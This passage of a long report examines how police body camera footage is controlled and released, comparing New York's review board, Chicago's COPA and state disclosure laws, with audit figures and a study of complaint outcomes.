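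Trawick's family complained to the Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city's police oversight body, independent of the department since 1993. The board can investigate officers and bring disciplinary charges. A police department judge then hears the case and makes a recommendation, and the police commissioner decides. State law sets a deadline of 18 months after the incident for bringing charges, which in Trawick's case was October 2020.

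The board asked for the footage repeatedly, but the department refused to share it or any other records. The department's longstanding practice was to give the board nothing until it had finished its own investigation, which often took more than a year. The board got the full video in January 2021, three months after the deadline. It took a lawsuit by Lowenkron's organization, in which a state judge found that the department had withheld the video "in bad faith".

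The board finished its investigation in June 2021, five months after getting the video. At that pace it could have met the deadline if the department had handed over the records at any point in the first year. In September 2023 the police judge recommended no discipline because the board had filed its charges too late, though she had "serious doubts" about Thompson's decisions.

### The review board's requests

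The board had trouble getting footage for ordinary complaints, not only for grave cases like Trawick's. An investigator sent a written request to a police liaison unit, which passed it to the legal unit for review, and then someone had to find the video. The department didn't catalog its footage systematically, and its cameras, unlike those in many other cities, didn't record their location, so the video could be hard to find if the complainant didn't know the officer's name or badge number. Investigators also had to agree not to investigate any unrelated misconduct they noticed while watching.

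In early 2020 the board published an analysis of cases in which the department had wrongly told it that no footage existed. This had happened in nearly one in five cases. Many of these answers may have been honest mistakes, since the department organized its files so poorly. But a wrong answer does more damage than a delay, because an investigator who believes there is no video may close the case. The board could count only the errors it eventually caught, so the real number may have been higher.

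The delays were also serious. In May 2020 the board sent 212 requests and the department answered 33. The pandemic slowed work that month, but the backlog had begun earlier. According to an internal board memo, oversight had "steadily grown worse" during a camera program intended mainly to help it.

The board cared so much because footage made its investigators roughly twice as likely to decide a complaint on the merits. In those cases they could determine whether the officer had broken the rules, instead of closing the case as inconclusive. The gap was smaller but still large in 2025. The board's executive director reported in *Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board* (Darche, 2025) that investigators decided about 81 percent of complaints with footage on the merits, and 54 percent of those without. Footage may not explain the whole gap, because a complainant who can't identify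 the officer or the place has a weaker case to begin with, and investigators are also less likely to find footage for it. Still, this is some of the better evidence that cameras settle disputed accounts, which Washington's trial was too small to show.

### Supervisors who approved almost everything

Police supervisors could watch the footage without asking anyone. Scheindlin had expected them to use it to catch unlawful stops, and the court-appointed monitor has checked whether they do. The NYPD Monitor's *NST Report* (2023) examined Neighborhood Safety Teams, units that Mayor Eric Adams had sent into high-crime areas to look for illegal guns. A sergeant or lieutenant reviews each stop, a captain inspects the precinct's stops, and a central audit section checks a sample. The monitor's team then judged the same stops from the paperwork and the video.

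The table gives the percentage that each reviewer found unlawful. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 are the current monitor's latest, from *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026).

| Reviewer | Special-unit stops, spring 2022 | Stops, late 2025 | Frisks, late 2025 | Searches, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's supervisor | 0% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Precinct inspection | 9% | 7% | 16% | 11% |
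| Central audit section | 27% | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Court monitor | 37% | 9% | 24% | 25% |

The lower figures for 2025 don't measure progress, because the 2022 column covers only 81 stops and the special units made more unlawful stops than other officers. But in both periods, the reviewers closest to the officer found the fewest problems. In late 2025, supervisors flagged about a fifth as many stops as the monitor did, and about a third as many frisks and searches.

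The monitor could be too strict, and it does disagree with the department about the law on frisks and searches. If a stop was unlawful, the monitor usually counts the frisk that followed as unlawful too, whereas the department judges the frisk separately. This disagreement doesn't affect the figures for stops. In 2022 the department's own auditors found far more unlawful stops than its supervisors did. A team of retired judges, who reviewed recordings from 2022 for the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), also found that supervisors very rarely identified unconstitutional stops.

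A likelier explanation is that many supervisors were reviewing their own work. In the monitor's wider sample of 184 special-unit stops, the reviewing sergeant or lieutenant had been at the scene of 150. To call one of those stops unlawful, they would have had to admit that they stood by while it happened. Some supervisors may also have watched little of the video. Sergeants are supposed to review five randomly chosen recordings each month, but when city auditors asked for the paperwork, the department couldn't produce it for 87 of 165 months, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025).

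From December 2018 to September 2022, the department had a better system, in which senior officials met with each precinct twice a year to review its stops and camera use. Jeff Schlanger, the deputy commissioner who started the meetings, told ProPublica that they made a difference. The department ended them without consulting the monitor, who thought that little was then being done with the central auditors' findings. The Fulcrum reported that the monitor more recently found the department had failed to audit stops by another special unit, the Community Response Team, so unconstitutional stops went undetected.

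Officers' conduct may still have improved a little. The monitor judged 85 percent of stops lawful in 2020 and 91 percent in late 2025. But those figures cover only stops that officers reported, and in a small check for late 2025, officers had failed to report 7 of 38 stops. The monitor also cannot estimate how many stops took place with the camera off. So the record of each stop that Scheindlin hoped for still has gaps, although 96 percent of the stops in the latest audit were recorded in full.

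### The department's reasons for withholding footage

During the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, the New York Police Department pledged to publish footage of "critical incidents", such as police shootings, within 30 days. By early December 2023, it had met that deadline for two of 380 such incidents. Officers had shot 28 civilians that year, and the department had released footage of seven of the shootings. A spokesperson cited an exception for laws and department policy but didn't say which ones applied.

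The department's most general reason for withholding footage is privacy. The concern is legitimate, because officers film people in their bedrooms and during medical emergencies. In the Richards case, though, the department cited the family's privacy without asking the family. It also seems to have refused other requests too readily. The comptroller's auditors found that it granted 344 of the 355 appeals it received from 2020 through 2024. People with strong claims are probably more likely to appeal, so its other refusals may have been sounder, but a department that reviewed requests carefully the first time wouldn't have to grant 97 percent of appeals. Delay was a bigger obstacle for most people. The department took an average of 133 business days, or about six months, to grant or deny a request.

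A second reason is that state law seals many records of arrests and prosecutions that end without a conviction. In March 2023 a department official told the City Council that this was an "insurmountable obstacle" to giving the review board direct access to footage. The concern has some substance, since Darche has testified that the board would need an exemption from the sealing laws to benefit fully from direct access. But those laws don't explain why the board had to ask for footage that wasn't sealed.

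The department also withheld footage while its own investigations were pending, which ended the Trawick case. Investigators have good reason to keep a video from witnesses before interviewing them, but the department let the officers under investigation watch first, and it published its Richards compilation a year before its investigators finished. It used unreleased footage to defend its officers, too. In spring 2023, officers in the Bronx shot Raul de la Cruz, who was having a schizophrenic episode, 28 seconds after they arrived. At a news conference that day, a commander cited the body camera video in describing the shooting as "fast, volatile and dangerous". Eight months later, the department still hadn't shown the video to the public, the family or the review board.

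### What has changed since 2023

On December 5, 2023, weeks after Umansky and Farooq asked about the practice, the department agreed to send the board footage in these cases within 90 days of a request. That deadline would have been soon enough to save the Trawick case, but 90 days is still a long time under an 18-month limit. The City of New York reports that in the first four months of its 2026 fiscal year, investigations that upheld a complaint took 463 days on average, which leaves less than three months to spare even if the complaint arrives on the day of the incident.

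The police were answering ordinary requests much faster by then. The board waited an average of 48 days for footage in 2019 and 58 in 2020, but between about 3 and 11 days from 2021 to mid-2023, according to board figures collected by Sourced. At a hearing summarized in citymeetings.nyc's *Improvements in NYPD's evidence provision to CCRB* (2025), Darche put the wait at eight days for 2023 and 2024. The wait later rose from 6 days in the first four months of fiscal 2025 to 14 in the same months of fiscal 2026, according to city figures.

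Scheindlin now thinks the police should no longer have sole custody of their video. The City Council tried a more modest change. A direct-access bill stalled in 2023, and a new version came before the Council in November 2025. According to Citizens Union's *Bill Memo November 19, 2025* (2025), it would have let the board's investigators search the department's servers remotely and store what they found, while the department kept sealed footage separate.

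Michael Gerber, the department's legal chief, warned that the process would take years, according to a news story reposted by the NYC PBA, the city's largest police union. Police officials also said that nowhere else in the country had such a law. Oversight bodies in Chicago, Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC, do have direct access, whatever the legal basis for it, as 17 organizations pointed out in Reinvent Albany's *Int. 1451-2025, Granting CCRB Direct Access to NYPD Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Footage* (2026).

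The union called the bill unnecessary because the department was already answering requests in about eight days. That is a fair point about speed, since direct access would save only a week or two on a typical request. The stronger argument for the bill is that investigators can't be sure they receive every relevant recording, because police staff decide which ones match a request. An investigator who is told there are none has no way to check. The system also depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the department, and the recent rise in waiting times shows that response times can get worse again after improving.

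The Council passed the bill in December 2025. Bolts' *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* reports that Mayor Adams vetoed it on December 31, his last day in office. The new Council overrode many of his late vetoes in January but let this one stand, so the board still has to ask the police for footage. Direct access wouldn't solve the board's other problems. The Marshall Project's *What Bodycams Tell Us About the Challenges of Policing the Police* reports that the board suspended several categories of investigation in December 2023 because of budget cuts, and Bolts found 4 of its 15 seats empty.

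Publication of footage has improved more. The department didn't consistently meet its 30-day target before Jessica Tisch became commissioner in November 2024, but it largely has since, according to *Mamdani mandates 30-day NYPD body camera release after delays under Adams*. Tisch achieved this before any new rule required it, so the earlier delays probably reflected the department's priorities more than privacy or the law.

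In March 2026 she and Mayor Zohran Mamdani made the 30-day limit a formal requirement. It applies when an officer shoots and injures a civilian or uses force that causes serious injury or death (Cumming and Hernandez, *NYPD body-worn camera footage policy standardized*, 2026). A deadline alone doesn't guarantee a complete video, since the Richards compilation was incomplete even though it came out in a week. In fatal cases the state attorney general also publishes footage, which took about three months in one recent case (*New York attorney general releases footage in fatal Manhattan police shooting investigation*, 2026).

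Discipline has changed less. In March 2024 officers killed Win Rozario, who was 19, during a mental health crisis, and one of the officers facing disciplinary charges retired before a trial. Mamdani responded in October 2026 by ordering a review of the department's use of force and giving its inspector general more money (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Directs First Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force*, 2026). The department will also give families the Force Investigation Division's final reports if they want them. Under that rule, Richards's parents could have learned from the department that its own investigators had recommended charges. None of the measures gives the review board direct access to footage, and the commissioner still makes the final decision on discipline.

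## Chicago, where an independent agency can publish the footage

Chicago gives its police oversight body much of what New York's review board has been asking for. Investigators at the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA) can open body camera footage themselves, and COPA decides what the public sees after a shooting. The city set up this system after withholding a video of a murder for a year.

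### The Laquan McDonald video

In October 2014 Officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. The police reported that McDonald had lunged at officers with a knife. According to ProPublica, a whistleblower then told Craig Futterman, a University of Chicago law professor, that a video existed and that officials were covering it up. Mayor Rahm Emanuel's administration refused to release the video until a judge forced it to in November 2015. The video showed McDonald walking away from the officers when Van Dyke fired.

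The video came from a police car's dashboard camera. Chicago's first small trial of body cameras began three months after the killing. A jury eventually convicted Van Dyke of murder, the police chief resigned, and the Justice Department investigated the department. The city's inspector general found 16 officers had taken part in an elaborate cover-up, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Can Turn Off Cameras While Being Questioned About Shootings* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them but won no convictions. The recording had existed since the night of the shooting, but it led to little accountability while only the city controlled it.

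### Access and release

COPA replaced an earlier oversight agency in 2017. It investigates shootings by officers, deaths in custody and complaints about excessive force or improper searches. At first its investigators had to file paper forms to get a video, but about a year later they got a login to the system that stores the footage. COPA's chief of investigations, Shannon Hayes, told ProPublica that the difference was "night and day".

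The police department still owns the recordings. Its current camera policy, *Special Order S03-14* (2026), bans anyone from sharing footage outside the department without the superintendent's authorization. But it recognizes COPA's responsibility for releasing video of certain incidents, and it lets COPA's investigators view footage at a clearance level that a city technology official authorizes.

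After the McDonald case, the city committed to releasing footage of shootings and other serious incidents within 60 days, and to letting the families of people who were shot see it first. The Adam Toledo case shows why it matters who releases the footage. In early 2021 Officer Eric Stillman shot and killed Toledo, who was 13, in what the police called an "armed encounter". Two weeks later the department put out an edited video with an arrow pointing at Toledo's hand and the label "Firearm". COPA published the full footage the same day. It appears to show Toledo dropping the gun and raising his empty hands just before the shot. In the Richards case in New York, outsiders needed a lawsuit and almost two years before they could compare the police version with the full footage.

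A court can override the 60-day limit. On June 5, 2025, Officer Krystal Rivera's partner shot and killed her during a foot chase. Eight days later, a judge in a related criminal case barred COPA from releasing anything about the shooting. News organizations challenged the order in August, just after the 60 days had run out, but a judge declined to lift it, the Illinois Answers Project reported. The court vacated the order on March 27, 2026, and COPA (2026) then published the footage, about ten months after the shooting. Protecting a trial can be a good reason for delay, but this order was very broad, covering "any materials" from both the criminal and the disciplinary investigations.

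These two cases suggest that COPA can publish quickly when no court blocks the release, but they are too few to show how often it meets its deadline. Jamie Kalven, a journalist who helped uncover the McDonald killing, thinks 60 days is too long. He also objects that COPA releases only the footage it considers relevant, and he wants the rules written into law. Privacy law still allows the city to redact some video and sound. When officers killed a 16-year-old in 2016, the city withheld the footage because he was a minor, but COPA published the footage of Toledo, who was also a minor.

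### Whether footage changed the outcome of complaints

Most complaints don't involve a shooting, and nobody publishes the video. These cases depend mainly on whether investigators can establish what happened. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether cameras helped investigators do this.

The researchers collected complaints to COPA and its predecessor from 2012 to 2020, then dropped 2012 because the city redrew some police districts that year. They also left out domestic violence cases, incidents in custody, and complaints that ended without a finding, often because the complainant hadn't signed a sworn statement. That left 2,117 complaints. Each ended in one of four findings:

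- *Sustained*: the evidence supports the complaint and the officer acted improperly.
- *Not sustained*: there isn't enough evidence to decide.
- *Exonerated*: the incident happened, but the officer broke no rule.
- *Unfounded*: the allegation is false.

The city's 22 police districts got cameras on different dates between June 2016 and December 2017, and the researchers used this staggered rollout to estimate the cameras' effect. Their model controls for lasting differences between districts, the season, citywide changes from year to year, and the age, race and sex of the complainant and the officer. The table shows their estimates beside the raw shares.

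| Finding | Share without cameras | Share with cameras | Estimated effect of cameras (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sustained | 48.6% | 16.8% | −5.5 | −16.1 to +5.1 |
| Sustained | 15.4% | 33.0% | +9.9 | −0.3 to +20.1 |
| Exonerated | 2.8% | 24.7% | −2.8 | −7.5 to +1.9 |
| Unfounded | 33.2% | 25.5% | −1.6 | −14.3 to +11.1 |

(The effects add up to zero because every complaint has exactly one finding.)

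An increase of 9.9 points from a base of 15.4 percent would greatly improve a complainant's chance of winning, but the interval just includes zero. The researchers' summary and the journal version, *The Effect of Body-Worn Cameras on the Adjudication of Citizen Complaints* (2023), also report a significant fall in "not sustained" findings. In the working paper, the average fall is not significant. The claim is based on a second model, which estimates the effect separately for each quarter after the cameras arrived. In that model, "not sustained" findings were 12 points lower in the second quarter, 17 points lower in the third, unchanged in the fourth, and 11 points lower after that. Sustained findings were 15 to 21 points higher in the second through fourth quarters and about 10 points higher after that.

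Police chiefs had predicted that footage would usually support the officer, which should have increased "exonerated" or "unfounded" findings. Neither rose, so when footage resolved a doubtful complaint, it seems to have favored the complainant more often. I wouldn't put much weight on this because the intervals are so wide. Some of the rise in sustained findings could also come from people with weak cases no longer complaining, since the Campbell review found that complaints fall modestly with cameras. The study can't show whether this happened because it measures the share of complaints that investigators upheld, not the number.

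### Cameras or the new agency

COPA opened in 2017, in the middle of the camera rollout, and half of the districts got their cameras in the last three months of that year. A more rigorous agency might uphold more complaints with or without video, so we need to know whether the study can separate the effect of the new agency from the effect of the cameras.

The model can only partly separate the effect of cameras from that of the new agency. The agency served the whole city, and the model removes any year-to-year change that affected every district equally. The raw share of "not sustained" findings fell by 32 percentage points, but the model attributes only 5.5 of those points to cameras. The raw share of exonerated officers rose almost ninefold, and the model attributes none of that rise to cameras.

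But the model adjusts for calendar year, and COPA replaced the previous agency partway through 2017. Complaints from late 2017 were more likely than those from early 2017 to involve both cameras and the new agency, and the model has no term for the changeover. The estimated effect of cameras could therefore include some of COPA's effect. Adjusting for each month of the study separately, rather than for year and season, would have mostly fixed this.

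After December 2017 every district had cameras, so although the data cover eight years, the clean comparisons between districts with and without them come from about 18 months. If footage became more useful later, for instance once COPA's investigators could search for it themselves, the change would be hard to detect with this study design. The study therefore can't be used to measure what direct access added.

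The researchers also checked whether the districts had followed similar trends before the cameras arrived and found no significant differences. But the standard errors in that check were 7 to 11 points, about as large as the effect they were looking for, so they could easily have missed a diverging trend.

The study suggests that cameras help settle disputed accounts. New York's figures suggest the same, and they come from a board that had to ask the police for every video.

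### The racial gap

Before Chicago police wore body cameras, Black and Hispanic complainants were much more likely than white complainants to have their cases end inconclusively. The raw figures changed as follows.

| Complainant | Not sustained, before | Not sustained, after | Sustained, before | Sustained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 16% | 21% | 45% |
| Black | 53% | 18% | 10% | 31% |
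| Hispanic | 50% | 15% | 14% | 27% |

The gap in "not sustained" findings almost disappeared. In the adjusted model, cameras reduced these findings by about 16 points more for Black than for white complainants, though this difference too is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The estimate for Hispanic complainants is about the same size but less certain.

The gap in sustained findings didn't close. Before cameras, white complainants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black complainants to have a complaint sustained, and afterwards they were 14 points more likely. There was no detectable difference in how much cameras helped each group. Çubukçu and colleagues' conclusion that cameras "even the playing field" is too strong. Their data suggest that investigators could reach a decision about equally often for each group, but still decided for white complainants more often.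 The figures for white complainants after cameras rest on only about 38 complaints, and the complaints may have differed in ways the data don't capture.

### Encounters that nobody recorded

The study counts a complaint as having a camera if the district had cameras on the day of the complaint, whether or not the officer recorded anything. On Thanksgiving Day 2017, Officer Eric Puszkiewicz pointed his gun at Marcus Smith, who was walking from a train station to his mother's car. The district had received cameras the month before, and the officers assured Smith that they had recordings of everything. But CBS 2's *Left in the Dark* reported that the video begins after Puszkiewicz had put the gun away. Cases like this one would make the study understate how much actual footage helps.

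CBS 2 obtained records of more than 340,000 investigatory stops from the start of 2018 to June 2020. Over 62,000 had no body camera video. Officers who didn't have to wear cameras, including some specialized teams, made about half of those stops. Officers who normally wore cameras recorded 86 percent of their stops at the start of 2018 and more than 92 percent by mid-2020. This is an improvement, but stops with only partial video count as recorded. In Smith's case, Puszkiewicz's paperwork indicated that footage existed.

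The department couldn't tell CBS 2 how often it had disciplined officers for breaking the camera rules, because it didn't track those violations separately. The journalists used lawsuits and COPA reports to find at least ten cases between 2016 and 2018 in which officers allegedly started recording late, stopped early or didn't record at all. In five of them, officers who used unnecessary force or profane language had switched the camera off during the encounter.

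Better equipment has since closed part of the gap. The cameras now save the two minutes before an officer presses the button, without sound, instead of the previous 30 seconds. Supervisors still review few recordings. The 2026 order has a lieutenant review one randomly chosen recording per shift, or about 66 a day across three shifts in each of 22 districts. The department had accumulated between 14 and 20 million videos by early 2026, roughly 4,000 to 6,000 a day since the rollout began, so perhaps one video in 60 to 90 gets a random review.

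### Who has the final say

COPA can only recommend discipline. It recommended a ten-day suspension for Puszkiewicz, but he took the case to a labor arbitrator, who decided that pointing the gun was justified and saw "no reason to mar the record" of such an officer.

The police superintendent can also object to COPA's recommendations, and a member of the civilian Chicago Police Board then settles the disagreement. In the most serious cases, the full board has traditionally held a public hearing and voted. In June 2023 it voted 5–3 to fire Sergeant Alex Wolinski, who had led a botched raid on the home of Anjanette Young, according to WTTW News' *Judge Upholds Decision to Fire CPD Sergeant Who Led Botched Raid* (2024). The courts upheld the decision, but a suburban police department hired him as a detective, as WTTW News' *CPD Sergeant Who Led Botched Raid at Home of Anjanette Young* (2026)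 reported.

So in Chicago, unlike in New York, the police chief doesn't make the final decision, but this arrangement has nearly stopped working for the worst cases. In 2023 the police union won an arbitrator's ruling that officers facing dismissal or a suspension of at least a year could have an arbitrator decide their case instead of the board. The City Council rejected the ruling 33–16. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Appellate court rules CPD discipline cases should remain public* (2025), a judge decided in March 2024 that officers could choose arbitration but that the hearings must be public, and an appeals court agreed in August 2025.

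The union appealed again, arguing that arbitration is inherently private and that no law requires it to be public. The Illinois Supreme Court heard the case on September 24, 2026 (Miller, *Illinois Supreme Court hears arguments on secret Chicago police disciplinary hearings*, 2026). Meanwhile, 31 cases were unresolved, including three in which the city wanted to fire officers who had caused deaths (WTTW News, *Illinois Supreme Court to Hear Arguments Sept. 24*, 2026).

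COPA's direct access removes the wait for video, but its investigations and the discipline that follows can still be slow. An officer who fired three shots at a suspected carjacker in April 2021 faced dismissal only after an investigation of more than five years, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officer Who Fired 3 Shots at Suspected Carjacker on 606 Trail* (2026). In the Toledo case, COPA found that Stillman should lose his job, but the board still hadn't decided almost three years after the shooting.

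### Switching cameras off after a shooting

Chicago police officers shot 19 people in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 12 in all of 2024, according to WTTW News. After a shooting, a supervisor takes the officer aside for a "public safety briefing" of seven set questions about injuries, shots fired, suspects at large and evidence that might disappear. Department policy requires both to turn off their cameras first. Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, asked for an order to stop this practice from the federal court that oversees Chicago's consent decree, a binding agreement to reform the police.

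The city argued that if officers had to record the briefing, their union would demand advance notice and a lawyer, which would delay urgent information. It described a 2024 shooting in which police learned from a briefing that an officer had fired at a second suspect and missed. They followed the path of his shots and found that one had gone into an occupied home. Raoul argued that a private conversation at that moment at least gives the impression that officers are agreeing on a story.

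Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided the dispute in her *Memorandum Order* of November 2025. State law exempts an officer from recording when the officer is "only in the presence of another law enforcement officer." Pallmeyer thought the city read this too broadly, because its reading would let officers search an empty home without recording. But she concluded that the law is meant to capture encounters with the public and that the briefing is an internal conversation, so officers may keep their cameras off during it.

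Pallmeyer ruled differently on the "walk-through", in which a more senior officer, the street deputy, may question the officer after watching the available footage. By then the scene is safe, and the deputy can ask anything needed to clarify the incident. She found that this amounts to an administrative interview, which the consent decree requires the police to record.

The ruling is reasonable as a reading of the law, but one of its arguments is weak. Pallmeyer reasoned that recording the briefing matters little because the officer's camera has already captured the shooting. But the camera may have started late or had its view blocked, and the officer's first account matters most in those cases. In answering the last of the seven questions, the officer can also add anything else the supervisor needs to know to protect the public or the evidence. As other safeguards, supervisors question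 the officers separately and the street deputy must pass on to COPA what they said, so COPA gets the first account secondhand, from the police. Chicago Appleseed, a legal reform group, criticized the ruling for undermining transparency and accountability.

The department's June 2026 order follows the ruling on both points. It also bars officers involved in a shooting from watching any footage before they write their first report, as civil rights groups had wanted. But the recorded walk-through may be of limited use in discipline. ProPublica reported that the contract the police union negotiated in 2023 prevents the city from using recordings of "post-incident conversations" in disciplinary cases.

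### Ninety days or forever

Until 2026, Chicago had never deleted a body camera video. The police union sued, and in January 2026 county judge Michael Mullen ruled that state law requires the city to destroy footage after 90 days unless someone has flagged it for one of seven reasons, such as a complaint or a use of force. He gave the city until March 23 to delete the backlog, according to WTTW News' *State Law Allows Chicago's Police Misconduct Agency to Investigate Fatal Police Shootings*. In the same case, he rejected the union's claim that COPA's investigators are not legally qualified to investigate fatal shootings.

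The union had a clear interest in deletion because the city had disciplined officers over old footage that nobody had flagged. Mullen also found that keeping the videos violates officers' privacy. Civilians have a privacy interest too, since the archive shows many of them in great distress. But the city warned that deletion would destroy evidence for lawsuits and make it harder for the consent decree's monitors to assess how officers behave.

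The flags are the weak point of the 90-day rule. Court records showed flags on fewer than 200,000 videos, less than 1 percent of the total. Yet officers recorded roughly 280,000 investigatory stops between 2018 and mid-2020 alone, and the department's 2026 order calls for a flag on every such stop. Some flags may have expired, since they guarantee only two years of storage. But many videos that should have been flagged probably never were, and under the ruling the city would delete those along with the rest.

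WTTW News reported in *Chicago Appeals Order Requiring Officials to Destroy Millions of Police Body-Worn Camera* that Mullen suspended his deletion order when the city appealed, and that a decision was expected to take more than a year. The June 2026 order sets the same 90-day period for unflagged recordings. COPA has no specific deadline for filing a complaint, so if the ruling stands, someone who complains in the fourth month may get a full investigation from COPA, which has direct access to the archive, but only after the video has been deleted.

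## Release of footage to the public across the United States

In New York and Chicago, journalists, lawyers and court monitors have fought over police footage for years. Most police killings happen in places that get less scrutiny, where the public's chance of seeing the video depends on state law and the police department's decisions. A count of one month's killings gives some idea of how often footage becomes public.

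### One month of police killings

ProPublica examined the 101 deaths at the hands of US law enforcement in June 2022, which involved 131 agencies in 34 states. The journalists chose a month far enough back that investigations should have finished. They confirmed that body camera footage existed for 79 of the deaths. More than a year after the deaths, the authorities or the victims' families had released it for 33.

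ProPublica then requested the footage of the other 46 deaths, with these results.

| Footage | Deaths | Share of the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | 33 | 42% |
| Supplied free after ProPublica's request | 6 | 8% |
| Offered for a fee | 14 | 18% |
| Refused, or request unanswered | 26 | 33% |

(Shares are rounded.)

Fees for footage ranged from $19 in Lowndes County, Georgia, to nearly $16,000 in Hillsborough County, Florida. Someone who only looked online could see footage of 42 percent of the deaths. Filing requests everywhere and paying every fee raised that to 67 percent, and even a national newsroom obtained no footage of the remaining third.

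In 14 cases, police released the footage because a law or department policy required it. Most of the other releases were apparently voluntary, and a department that can choose is likely to publish the videos that support its account. After police in Raleigh, North Carolina, killed Daniel Turcios, they released an edited video to support their description of a man high on drugs who threatened them with a knife. Public pressure later got the full video and a toxicology report released. Dawn Blagrove, an attorney who helps families get footage in the state, told ProPublica that these gave a very different picture, in which officers chased Turcios and shot him in front of his family.

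The count is complete for June 2022, but one month is a small sample for estimating a national rate. If we treat that month as a random draw from similar months, the 95 percent interval for the share already public runs from about 31 to 53 percent. About three deaths per state are too few to show which state laws work best. The count doesn't separate full releases from edited ones, and it doesn't show that the unreleased videos contain misconduct. It also covers only deaths, and police probably publish less footage of ordinary encounters, where they face less pressure.

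### What state laws require

State laws differ mainly in who decides whether to release footage and in whether they set a deadline. In the table below, the rules for North Carolina, Pennsylvania and California are as ProPublica described them in 2023. South Carolina's rules date from 2015 and Colorado's from 2020 and 2021.

| State | Who decides on public release | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Police or prosecutors, at their discretion | None |
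| North Carolina | A judge | None |
| Pennsylvania | Police and prosecutors, who can withhold evidence | The public must ask within 60 days |
| California | State law, with exceptions | 45 days after the incident |
| Colorado | State law, if someone has complained of misconduct | 21 days after a request |

In June 2015 South Carolina became the first state to require police to wear cameras, once the state funded them, but the same law exempts the footage from public records requests. The law was a response to the killing of Walter Scott, whom a North Charleston police officer shot in the back as he ran away that April. A bystander filmed the shooting, and the video was public within days. If only an officer's camera had recorded it, the law would have let police withhold the video indefinitely. ProPublica found that Alabama and Kansas also made footage confidential by default.

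North Carolina requires a court order before the public can see footage. A judge is independent of the police, but the video stays secret unless someone goes to court. In three of the June 2022 killings, police cited this law when they refused ProPublica's requests. Even relatives have to petition a judge for a copy. Without a court order, they can only ask to watch the video at a police station, where police officials may sit in the room and choose which parts to show them. Alabama adopted nearly the same law in June 2023.

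Pennsylvania lets people request footage, but its rules make the footage hard to get. People must apply in person or by certified mail within 60 days of the incident, and police and prosecutors can withhold anything they consider evidence in an investigation. Someone who waits for the investigation to finish will probably miss the deadline. Philadelphia signed a $12.5 million contract for cameras in 2017. From then until ProPublica's review, its police killed at least 27 people, and the public saw body camera video of two of those deaths.

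Release deadlines shift the burden to the police, who have to justify withholding a video. California allows a delay if release would substantially interfere with an investigation. Colorado allows a delay for the same reason, but only until 45 days after the allegation of misconduct. Some cities set shorter limits, including 72 hours in Seattle and a week in Akron, Ohio, while Chicago allows 60 days. In late 2026, officials in Madison, Wisconsin, were considering a 15-day limit, according to Police1's *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS* (2026). The Madison police did not promise to get body cameras until after a fatal shooting.

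A deadline doesn't guarantee that police will release footage on time. New York long ignored its 30-day pledge, and although Colorado's law is stronger than a pledge, getting footage there can still require a lawyer. In May 2025, Officer Carlos Bowdre of the Wheat Ridge police pressed his gun to an unarmed man's head and threatened to shoot him. The department fired Bowdre a few months later. When the news outlet Blue Surveillance requested the video, the department refused and released it only after a lawyer demanded access in writing, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Police bodycam footage in Colorado exposes ‘egregious’ misconduct* (2026).

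Discipline worked in Wheat Ridge without any publicity. But the outlet's director, Andrew Fraieli, learned of the case only because he noticed Bowdre's name in a state database of police certifications. Colorado's 21-day deadline for releasing a video starts when someone asks for it, so it doesn't apply to incidents that outsiders haven't heard of.

Lobbying groups for police and prosecutors have done much to keep the stricter laws in place. ProPublica reports that the North Carolina Sheriffs' Association blocked changes to the state's law after 2020, and that similar groups helped defeat two bills in Alabama and repeated attempts to change the law in Kansas.

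### Arguments for keeping footage private

Nobody in this debate seriously proposes publishing all footage, since most of the people officers film never agreed to it. Some online video channels already request footage of drunk-driving arrests and publish it as entertainment. In *ICE Agents to Wear Body Cameras But the Fix is In*, Stanley (2026) repeats the ACLU's recommendation to publish footage when the public interest is compelling, as after a shooting, and to protect recordings that invade privacy and matter little to the public. This rule would settle most cases, since police shootings are a tiny share of all recordings.

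Deciding whether to release footage is harder when the person with the most privacy at stake has died. In June 2022, police in Topeka, Kansas, surrounded Christopher Kelley, a Marine veteran in a mental health crisis who was holding a knife. After almost an hour, three officers shot and killed him. The district attorney said that Kelley had charged at the police. Kansas law lets a victim's family view the footage within 20 days of asking, and the family's attorney, who has seen it, told ProPublica that Kelley was running for a gap between the officers. The family wants the video published, but the city refused ProPublica's request, saying that release "is not in the public's interest".

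The Kansas rule follows an old compromise by giving the recorded person access without publishing the video. South Carolina's law, despite its secrecy toward the public, entitles the person recorded to a copy. Private access can help someone decide whether to complain or sue, and it avoids most of the harm to bystanders, but it does much less to inform the public. Kelley's family can describe what they saw, but outsiders cannot tell whether their description or the district attorney's is more accurate. Private access works best for ordinary stops and searches, where the main question is what happened to one person. After a killing, the public also has to judge the officials who investigated it.

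Police departments more often withhold footage by citing an open investigation, as eleven of the agencies ProPublica contacted did. Protecting witness statements and a fair trial can justify a delay, but many state laws don't limit how long it can last. Police in Savannah, Georgia, killed Saudi Arai Lee in June 2022 after he told an officer he had a permit to carry a gun, pulled out his wallet and showed the weapon. More than a year later, neither his family nor the public had seen the footage, because the agencies said the case was still under investigation. In Topeka, the district attorney cleared the officers within three months, so a possible criminal trial can't explain why that video stayed secret.

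A city can release footage quickly without stopping the criminal process, as Akron did. Officers there shot Jayland Walker 46 times in June 2022, and within a week the city released video from eight officers' cameras. A grand jury decided against charges the following spring. We can't know whether the publicity affected the jurors, but secrecy wouldn't have kept them free of influence either, because police usually give their own account of a shooting right away. Colorado addresses the problem more directly by letting anyone facing charges over the incident object to the release and requiring a judge to rule quickly.

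### Who pays for redaction

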